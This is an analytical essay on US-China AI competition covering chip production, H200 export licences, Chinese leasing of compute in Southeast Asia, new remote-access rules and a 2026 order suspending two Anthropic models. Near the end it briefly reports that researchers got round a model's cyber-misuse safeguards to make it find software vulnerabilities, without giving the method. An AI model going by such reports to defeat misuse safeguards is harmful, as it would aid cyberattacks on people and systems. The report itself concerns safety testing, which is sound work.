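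Some analysts are more optimistic about China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to them. But a die isn't a finished chip, and SemiAnalysis also names memory as the bottleneck. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind in HBM, while Epoch AI says two. If Futurum is right, Chinese memory will be good enough sooner than Epoch AI expects, but Huawei would still need far more of it.

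China is building its own chips and computing capacity, but much less than it would like. By May 2026, BIS had licensed the sale of about 879,000 American chips to Chinese companies. These would have provided at least as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the sale would have roughly doubled China's new supply from these two sources.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

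The gap between models is much smaller. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It based this on an index that combines many tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

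Both figures predate most of the models released in 2026. They may also understate the lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests and American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. But even a one-year lag would be surprisingly short if China had only a twenty-fifth of the compute.

Besides the chips Huawei makes each year, Chinese developers still have Nvidia chips they bought earlier, including the weaker versions that Washington used to allow, and they rent compute abroad. McGuire found that American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones. That ratio may be closer to the real difference in resources than the twenty-fivefold gap in chip production.

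Training one model also takes only part of a developer's compute. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a forecast that running models will use up to two thirds of all AI compute in 2026. A Chinese company with fewer customers can devote a larger share of its compute to training.

Finally, a large difference in compute is equivalent to a fairly short time when the whole field is moving fast. McGuire gives a growth rate of 4.2 times a year for the compute in the largest training runs. Suppose that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by two thirds each year. Frontier developers then gain the equivalent of 4.2 × 3, or 12.6, times as much compute each year. If a Chinese developer improves at the same rate from a lower starting point, its lag in years is:

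lag = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(12.6)

A developer with a quarter of the compute would be about seven months behind, one with a tenth would be eleven months behind, and one with a twenty-fifth, fifteen months. The calculation is crude and assumes that Chinese researchers find or copy new methods as fast as American ones. They can learn a good deal from published research and the outputs of American models. But the calculation shows that a seven-month lag is compatible with a severe shortage of chips.

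The chip shortage has a larger effect on how much a country can do with its models. A country with equally good models but a tenth of another's chips can serve about a tenth as many users or run a tenth as many automated programmers. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its main constraint.

DeepSeek's experience also suggests that Chinese chips are a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia because it couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The evidence is less clear for its next major model, DeepSeek V4, which was released in April 2026. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Reuters reported Ascend chips were used for some of V4's training. But training includes a very expensive first stage and several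 cheaper later ones, and Huawei hasn't said which of them used its chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but to use Chinese ones at a higher cost when they have to.

### The H20 and the H200

Washington has changed its mind several times about which chips China may buy. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall within the Biden administration's limits. The Trump administration restricted it in the spring of 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of over $5 billion. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company said the government had assured it that it would grant licences. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), published in August, noted that this assurance did not settle how many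 chips Washington would allow. That month, the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

By then Beijing was less interested. ServerNews reports that the H20 ban had alarmed Chinese officials, who began pressing companies to switch to domestic chips. Regulators also discouraged companies from buying the H20 once it was available again.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The United States was to receive 25 per cent of the revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the fee as a tariff on chips imported into the United States before they go on to China. The chips have to enter the United States anyway for independent testing. The government probably chose an import tariff because the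 US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule sets conditions on supply, customer screening and testing, and limits shipments of each product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States. IFP estimated that this would allow about 787,500 H200s, or 817,000 chips including AMD's equivalent. It took Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold worldwide, assumed that about half were H200s and that three quarters of those stayed in the United States, and halved the result. IFP thought the true limit could be as high as a million chips.

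### Approved, shipped and delivered

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the licensing totals public in November 2026. BIS approved about 26 per cent of the chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approved total is within IFP's estimated range for the cap, so BIS may have approved nearly as many chips as its own rule allowed, and the low approval rate may not reflect strict screening.

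US approvals varied widely by company. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, report that the US approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted, but all the chips requested by Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and the car maker BYD (4,000). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* notes that the data don't show how many of the approved chips were shipped to China.

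Other reports suggest that few H200 chips reached the mainland. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Three months later, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 chips were in storage in Hong Kong.

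| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD apply for licences | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approves | more than 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Beijing's expected limit on imports | possibly under 200,000 | reported July 2026 |
| In storage in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | reported November 2026 |
| Received by each of several large Chinese companies | about 10,000 | by November 2026 |

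The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 H200s is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the price IFP gives for Chinese orders, those chips would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China for the quarter that ended in October, equivalent to at most about 89,000 H200s, and much lower sales in the previous quarter. Nvidia may not have booked most of the stockpile as sold, some of the chips may have come through other sellers, or the two anonymous sources for the figure may be wrong. If the sources are right, most of the chips must have arrived after Kessler's testimony, because his statement also covered Hong Kong.

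The companies' allowances present a similar problem. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts them at up to 100,000 chips each and says most must stay outside the mainland, but Tencent's American approval was for 150,000. The number of chips a company may buy, the number it may bring into the mainland and the number it has received are evidently quite different.

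### Which side feared dependence

Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking around $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules still allow.

Until November, the Chinese government was the main obstacle. It let in limited numbers of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted companies to prefer domestic chips for running models. CNA attributes the limits to Beijing's concern about depending on American technology. Xu gives the same reason for Huawei's strategy, saying that Chinese chips are less powerful than imported ones but their supply is guaranteed.

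Defenders of the sales expect them to make China dependent. Beijing seems to agree, which is why it restricted the purchases. This is a problem for the defenders' argument, because a buyer that foresees the seller's influence may choose to stay independent even if that means delays and high prices, as it did for Chinese developers.

In December 2025, McGuire offered a different explanation, calling China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The offer of the H200 days earlier fits that explanation. It fits less well with what Beijing did next, which was to hold back large imports for most of a year despite having permission to buy a much better chip. Beijing might have been holding out for Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which Nvidia had asked to sell but Trump never approved. It seems most likely that Beijing was both bargaining and afraid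 of dependence.

Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November 2026 but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS had announced its new limits on remote access the day before, and Huang, the strongest advocate of the sales, had left the company the previous week.

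Neither side lost much. The sales had been about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, and Chinese companies had received too few chips to have come to depend on them. The H200 trade therefore gave neither government much leverage over the other. It might have given more if Beijing had let in all 879,000 chips and Chinese companies had planned their next models around them.

### What the orders cost American customers

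Making chips for China can also leave fewer for Americans. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight stacks of the same type. IFP calculates that if the supply of this memory can't grow, every 100,000 H200s made for China delay up to 75,000 B200s. A B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H200, so American customers lose about 1.7 units of computing power for every unit that China gains.

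This applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and IFP found only weak evidence that exporting them at current prices would deprive American customers. But Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million. By IFP's ratio, making the other 1.3 million would have delayed up to 975,000 B200s, though the January rule's cap made that very unlikely. By early March, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s, enough to delay up to about 190,000 B200s.

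These are upper limits, because memory suppliers can expand production and the shortage might lie elsewhere. But there is some direct evidence of a trade-off, since in March Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity from H200s to its newest chips for American customers while it waited for Beijing. If IFP is right about the shortages, it is hard to see how chips made for China in 2026 could meet the January rule's condition that exports not divert capacity from American customers. Any of those chips now stored in Hong Kong have deprived American customers of computing power without giving it to anyone else.

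### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Brookings argues that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in its own, and the more customers Huawei will have. Once Huawei's chips are nearly as good as American ones, its large business in phones and networks could help it sell them around the world. Brookings would therefore let Nvidia and AMD sell China capable chips, though not their best. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, made much the same case when he lobbied for permission to sell the H200 to China.

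The mechanism is plausible. Huawei has gained customers that would probably have bought from Nvidia. These customers' engineers also find and help fix faults in Huawei's software, which Epoch AI thinks could become self-reinforcing. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, claims that leading Chinese developers care much less about Nvidia's CUDA software than they did two years ago.

China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before the United States imposed export controls in October 2022, so the controls can't have started that effort. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 that raised about 139 billion yuan, or over $20 billion. A year later, its *Made in China 2025* plan set a target of 70 per cent domestic supply for core components and materials by 2025. CXMT, now its main maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), was founded in 2016. Huawei announced its first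 Ascend chips in 2018, and SMIC was making chips with a 7-nanometre process by the summer of 2022.

Even this comparison is imperfect. The United States restricted Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC's factories in 2020, so some of the effort before 2022 was also a response to American pressure. The fund and the 2025 plan predate those restrictions and are therefore better evidence that Beijing wanted its own chip industry even without that pressure.

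If American restrictions caused China to invest more in AI chips, that investment should have risen faster than its existing trend after each new restriction, and faster than investment in industries that Washington did not restrict. China became a leading producer of solar panels and electric cars with heavy state support and no comparable American embargo, so rapid progress in chips is weak evidence that an embargo was necessary. Stronger evidence would be that companies happy with Nvidia changed suppliers soon after a restriction and went back when Washington lifted it.

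The H20 episode comes closest to such a test. After the restriction in 2025, Chinese officials pushed companies towards domestic chips, as Brookings would predict, and they kept pushing after Washington reversed itself. Beijing may have followed this policy in any case. Alternatively, the ban may have changed its policy, and the change outlasted the ban because Beijing no longer trusted American supply. The second explanation supports the claim that controls can backfire, but it also undermines the proposed remedy, because if the damage to trust is lasting, selling H200s now will do little to slow Huawei down.

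The controls on chips, which Brookings discusses, give Huawei customers, but the controls on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. China may therefore be trying harder to make chips and still making fewer than it would have without any controls. McGuire and Epoch AI both attribute much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls.

The clearest effect so far may be on the direction of Chinese research. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, because it can't get the machines it needs to make its transistors much smaller. The export controls don't cover most of the equipment that joins the layers. At Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of this equipment, China's share of sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. But Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique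 in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits two years earlier.

### Military use

The House committee stresses in its release that BIS approved sales to companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026 but soon withdrew that version, then listed them again in June, after BIS had approved chip sales to them. Being listed means that the Pentagon sees a connection with the armed forces or the defence industry. It doesn't show that a company would use these chips for military work, and Tencent and Alibaba have civilian businesses large enough to use all of theirs.

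Better evidence shows that the Chinese military buys American chips, though in small numbers. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), CSET identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. Reuters found in 2024 that military institutes and universities had continued to buy Nvidia chips after the controls began, mostly a few at a time. Such records omit secret purchases, so the real numbers could be much higher. The records also rarely show how the buyer used the chips.

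American models have military uses too. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Their paper described a prototype, and Reuters reported no evidence that the army had put it into service.

The connection between American chips and Chinese military models is less direct. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips, and Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese military was increasingly seeking DeepSeek's models in its tenders. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a vehicle that it said used a DeepSeek model. The tenders show only what the military wants to buy, and Norinco may have overstated what the vehicle could do. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the military can use the models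 without getting DeepSeek's help or buying the chips used to train them.

Controls on large exports do little to stop a military institute from buying eight chips through an intermediary or downloading a model. They are more likely to matter if the army wants to train its own frontier model or run very large numbers of AI systems at once in a war.

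## Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia

While Beijing was limiting imports of the H200, Chinese developers were already using newer Nvidia chips abroad. Data-centre companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia bought the chips and rented them out over the internet. The developers could train models on some of the best American hardware, but people outside China could cut off their access.

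### How the leases work

From October 2023, a company based in China needed a US licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, but a Malaysian company buying them for its own data centre did not. The Malaysian company could install thousands of chips in the state of Johor and lease them to a customer in Shanghai. The customer's engineers would log in from China, upload their data and code, train a model and download the weights, while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

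Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. Tencent's deal works out to $80,000 a chip, twice the price Epoch AI assumes for buying the newer B300, though the rent presumably also covers servers, electricity and a building. According to a Financial Times report cited by TechSpot, Alibaba and ByteDance had moved the training of their latest language models to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The shift began in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20.

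Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan. Chips usually last three to five years, so many operators will need new ones before their leases end.

### How much compute they rent

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the most detailed public estimate. It counts chips from every source except the H200s that the US government licensed for China, and gives the total in H100 equivalents.

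| Source of compute | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, Chinese companies hold about 1.8 million H100 equivalents at home and rent about 1 million more abroad. Rented compute is their largest single source, at 36 per cent of the total.

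The estimate for rented chips is also the least certain. The author simulated the likely size of known projects, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. A colleague who worked from the needs of Chinese models also arrived at about 2.8 million, but this supports only the total, not the rented share.

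UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which projected in October 2026 that rented compute would be 24 per cent of China's total by the end of the year and 31 per cent a year later, with about three quarters of it in Southeast Asia. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Huawei added a good deal to the domestic stock during 2026. Even the IFP's lower share would be a large addition to China's domestic compute.

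Distance from China is probably not a serious obstacle to using this compute for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do so, because of the delay in sending data that far. But in training, the chips constantly exchange data with one another, and they are usually in the same building, so the distance to Beijing matters much less. Alibaba and ByteDance also reportedly train their main models this way. A better reason for caution is that the million H100 equivalents are spread over many sites, so no one company could use them all for a single model.

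Smuggling has probably supplied less than half as much. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran a similar simulation, which first gave 240,000 H100 equivalents, then 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Because one case raised the estimate by 30 per cent, the exact number deserves little weight. Chip for chip, though, smuggled chips matter more to leverage than rented ones, because no foreign operator can turn them off and their owners lose only Nvidia's support.

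### Megaspeed

Although renting chips to a Chinese company seemed lawful, shipping them to China without a licence was clearly illegal. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company with subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, was involved in diverting chips to China.

Much of what the public knows about Megaspeed's business comes from company records and the press. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces it to 7Road International, which took the name Megaspeed in March 2023. Bloomberg described it as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and reported that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, making it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian companies.

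According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It has announced no charges against Megaspeed, although it says it has charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

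On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to receive anything covered by US export rules, and usually do not get one. The reason BIS gave, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), was a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but BIS did not say that any chip had reached China. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed says that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it.

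The claims about Alice Huang, whose relationship with Jensen Huang drew public attention to the case, are even less settled. Press reports say some US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, CNN found that officials disagreed about the evidence, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion.

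Even if Megaspeed turns out to have done nothing illegal, Washington was slow to use its power over this foreign operator. Two years passed between the start of the investigation and the listing, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS required it to. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

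The Biden administration had tried to limit the growth of foreign data centres with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The White House (2025) said it was essential not to move this technology offshore. The rule's country caps would have allowed Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia a combined total of roughly 200,000 H100 equivalents, not counting chips for specially approved companies. If ChinaTalk's total and IFP's regional share are both about right, Chinese companies alone rent about 770,000 there.

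The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply, but did not formally rescind it for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed most of the old one. BIS kept its claim to worldwide authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that claim, it would have little control over chips made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia.

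The new rule's threshold of 12 million TPP for Chinese and other restricted customers equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre outside the United States will exceed this threshold. Linked data centres that share their work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings.

A cluster at the threshold would take up only a small part of a modern data centre. If it used B300s, it would draw about half a megawatt at the rates used above for the Emirati campus, while Malaysia's 117 data centres have an average maximum demand of about 200 megawatts each. INF Tech's lease would be about seven times the threshold if its chips were B200s, and Tencent's is 45 times the threshold.

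A Chinese company could still use 758 H100s to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, without the operator needing a licence under this provision. DeepSeek reported that training V3, which was released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s would need about five months. The resulting model would be far behind the frontier of late 2026.

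The older control from 2023 can apply below the threshold. BIS now says that it covers any data centre where a Chinese company is the main user, with more than half of the compute. Consider two invented cases:

- An operator has 10,000 H100s and leases 1,000 to Chinese customers. They use only a tenth of the site but get 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies.
- An operator has 700 H100s and leases 400 to one Chinese company. This comes to 6.3 million TPP, well under the threshold, but it is 57 per cent of the site, so the older control applies on BIS's reading.

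The rule makes chip sellers responsible for much of the checking. National Law Review explains that a seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use. A data centre that keeps its customers secret will therefore find it hard to buy more chips.

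Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt from this rule, but not from the limit on serving Chinese customers. Oracle could therefore import chips into Johor without a licence under the country rule, but might still need one to rent them to ByteDance.

Operators that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or posts to show a user, are exempt. ByteDance could use the exemption for TikTok's video feed but not for training a chatbot. The system must be used for nothing else, which will be difficult to check from outside because the same chips can do both jobs.

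### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover computing capacity, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over rented compute. That bill passed the House but has not become law. WilmerHale observes that BIS had apparently thought it needed the new law, and that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

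The restriction on new shipments has the strongest legal basis, since BIS has long set conditions on where chips go and what they are used for. BIS has a weaker claim over chips already abroad, because it relies on treating a change of use as a "transfer" within the foreign country, even if the chips stay in the same rack and the operator had no part in importing them.

The most contentious claim is that the 2023 control always covered data centres whose main user was Chinese. If so, many leases that lawyers considered legal were violations. BIS advises the companies concerned to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "significant but contestable". They may be useful to BIS even if a court would reject them, because an operator that fears a penalty for old leases has a reason to cooperate over new ones.

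The US government was divided. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list in June 2025*, the New York Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions. The New York Times also reported that a Malaysian data centre due to serve a Chinese technology company belongs to a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. This reported conflict of interest doesn't prove that the firm's interests affected his decisions.

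### The first reactions

Malaysia gave way quickly. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, that data-centre operators should comply. After BIS listed Megaspeed, the trade ministry had operators told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services.

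This went further than the Entity List could alone. The listing cuts Megaspeed off from new American chips and spare parts, but the company could keep running the chips it already has. It can't run them in Malaysia if it loses its space and services there. The American measure therefore owed much of its immediate effect to the host government.

Malaysia had a lot to lose by refusing. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of all investment approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with 38 billion from China. The rule also provides for penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, which include import restrictions and new licence requirements,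 according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

Investors had not left by late November, but a property consultant in Johor said they had become more selective. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* quotes an analyst who expects slower spending into 2027, especially in Malaysia and Thailand, while companies wait to learn who will get licences. The effect on Chinese tenants will be clearer after the February deadline. BIS has said it will decide case by case, so the rule could end most of the leases or let most continue.

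### Who can cut off whom

| Who acts | What it can stop | How quickly | Main cost to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | New chips and parts for an operator | At once | Lost American sales, Chinese retaliation |
| US government | An existing lease, by pressing the operator | About 90 days | The same, and a possible court case |
| Operator | The tenant's access | The same day | Lost rent and a broken contract |
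| Host government | Power, permits or services | Days or weeks | Lost investment |
| Chinese tenant | Its payments | When the contract allows | Loss of much of its best compute |

The Chinese company renting the chips is in the weakest position. It can't seize the machines, and its own government has no authority in Johor. If it leaves while advanced chips are scarce, the operator can probably find another customer, though an operator that built its site for one Chinese company might take longer to find one.

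Washington's power over an operator depends on how soon the operator will need more chips. Operators that miss the rule's deadline face "future export restrictions", which would badly hurt a company that wants to expand or has to replace its chips during a seven-year lease. A company with new chips and no plans to grow could ignore the threat for several years, unless the host government stepped in as Malaysia's did.

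Beijing also has leverage through its rare-earth exports. When Washington extended its export controls in 2025 to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms, China restricted those exports. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Tan notes that China makes 93 per cent of the world's supply of a type of magnet that the American defence industry needs. Washington might therefore hesitate to end the leases, even though the companies renting the chips could do little to stop it.

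How much would a complete cut-off hurt? The formula used above for China's lag gives a rough answer. Without rented compute, Chinese developers would have 76 per cent of their present total on IFP's figures and 64 per cent on ChinaTalk's:

ln(1 ÷ 0.76) ÷ ln(12.6) ≈ 0.11 years

ln(1 ÷ 0.64) ÷ ln(12.6) ≈ 0.18 years

That is a further lag of only one to two months for the country as a whole. For a company that did four fifths of its training abroad, the same formula gives a lag of nearly eight months. Both figures are probably too low, because the remaining compute would include many Huawei chips that are hard to train on. Still, the threat seems much more serious for a few large developers than for China.

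### Was renting safer than selling?

Those who would leave the leases alone argue that Washington could end them in an emergency, but can't recover chips once they are sold. Tan sets out this argument and adds that the United States could "pull this lever only once", so using it early would waste it. Renting may also let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, since US law allows the agencies to collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers.

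The point about recovery is right about the chips, but the claim that the leverage works only once assumes a total ban. A licence that BIS can renew, attach conditions to or refuse lets it bargain repeatedly, as Humain's licence does in Saudi Arabia. The intelligence argument is also weaker in Southeast Asia than it first appears, because many operators there are not American. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably chose foreign data centres partly because the US government can see less of what happens there.

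Critics reply that the leases gave Chinese companies the capability that the chip controls were meant to deny them. It is fairly clear that Alibaba and ByteDance could not simply have moved the same work to domestic hardware, because Huawei couldn't meet demand even in China and DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. Alibaba and ByteDance could also keep the weights of any model they had finished, and Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to use.

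The leases may also have weakened Washington's position in the H200 negotiations. Tan argues that access to frontier chips abroad made Beijing feel less dependent on buying American chips. If so, Beijing was able to refuse most of the H200s in 2026 partly because its largest companies were renting better chips in Johor. Restricting the leases should then make the offer of licensed chips more valuable, although Nvidia has since stopped selling them to China.

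Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. Some analysts call this a loophole. It would let Chinese developers go on training with American chips, but US courts could order an operator to cut them off, and the US government would not need Malaysia's help.

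## Access to models without chips

A customer that only pays for access to a model has no chips to keep and no weights to copy, so it should have less leverage than one that buys or rents chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two American models in one evening, whereas BIS gave data-centre operators 90 days to get licences for their Chinese tenants. But how much a customer loses when it is cut off depends on what it can use instead.

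### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required an export licence and treated a foreigner's use of the model over the internet as an export. The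 letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic switched both models off that evening for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

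The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who got round Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the finding, says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Froman mentions two other explanations in circulation in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. The other is that the order continued a quarrel between the company and the Pentagon. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

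The government withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos again, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nearly 19 days after the letter arrived. Foreign partners in Glasswing waited longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

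In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and compute for testing them. All the known concessions came from Anthropic. Washington doesn't seem to have asked any foreign government for anything, so although the episode is good evidence that Washington can cut access quickly, it provides no evidence that doing so can change a foreign state's conduct.

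The order worked quickly because Anthropic is an American company that the government could prosecute, whereas Washington needed two years to blacklist Megaspeed, a foreign operator. The order was also much less targeted than a threat against a single government would need to be. A developer can close a ministry's account without checking anyone's passport, though officials might then sign up under other names.

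Washington may not have had the legal power to give the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules cover the release of technology, and that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a customer who collects enough answers can copy some of the model's abilities. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

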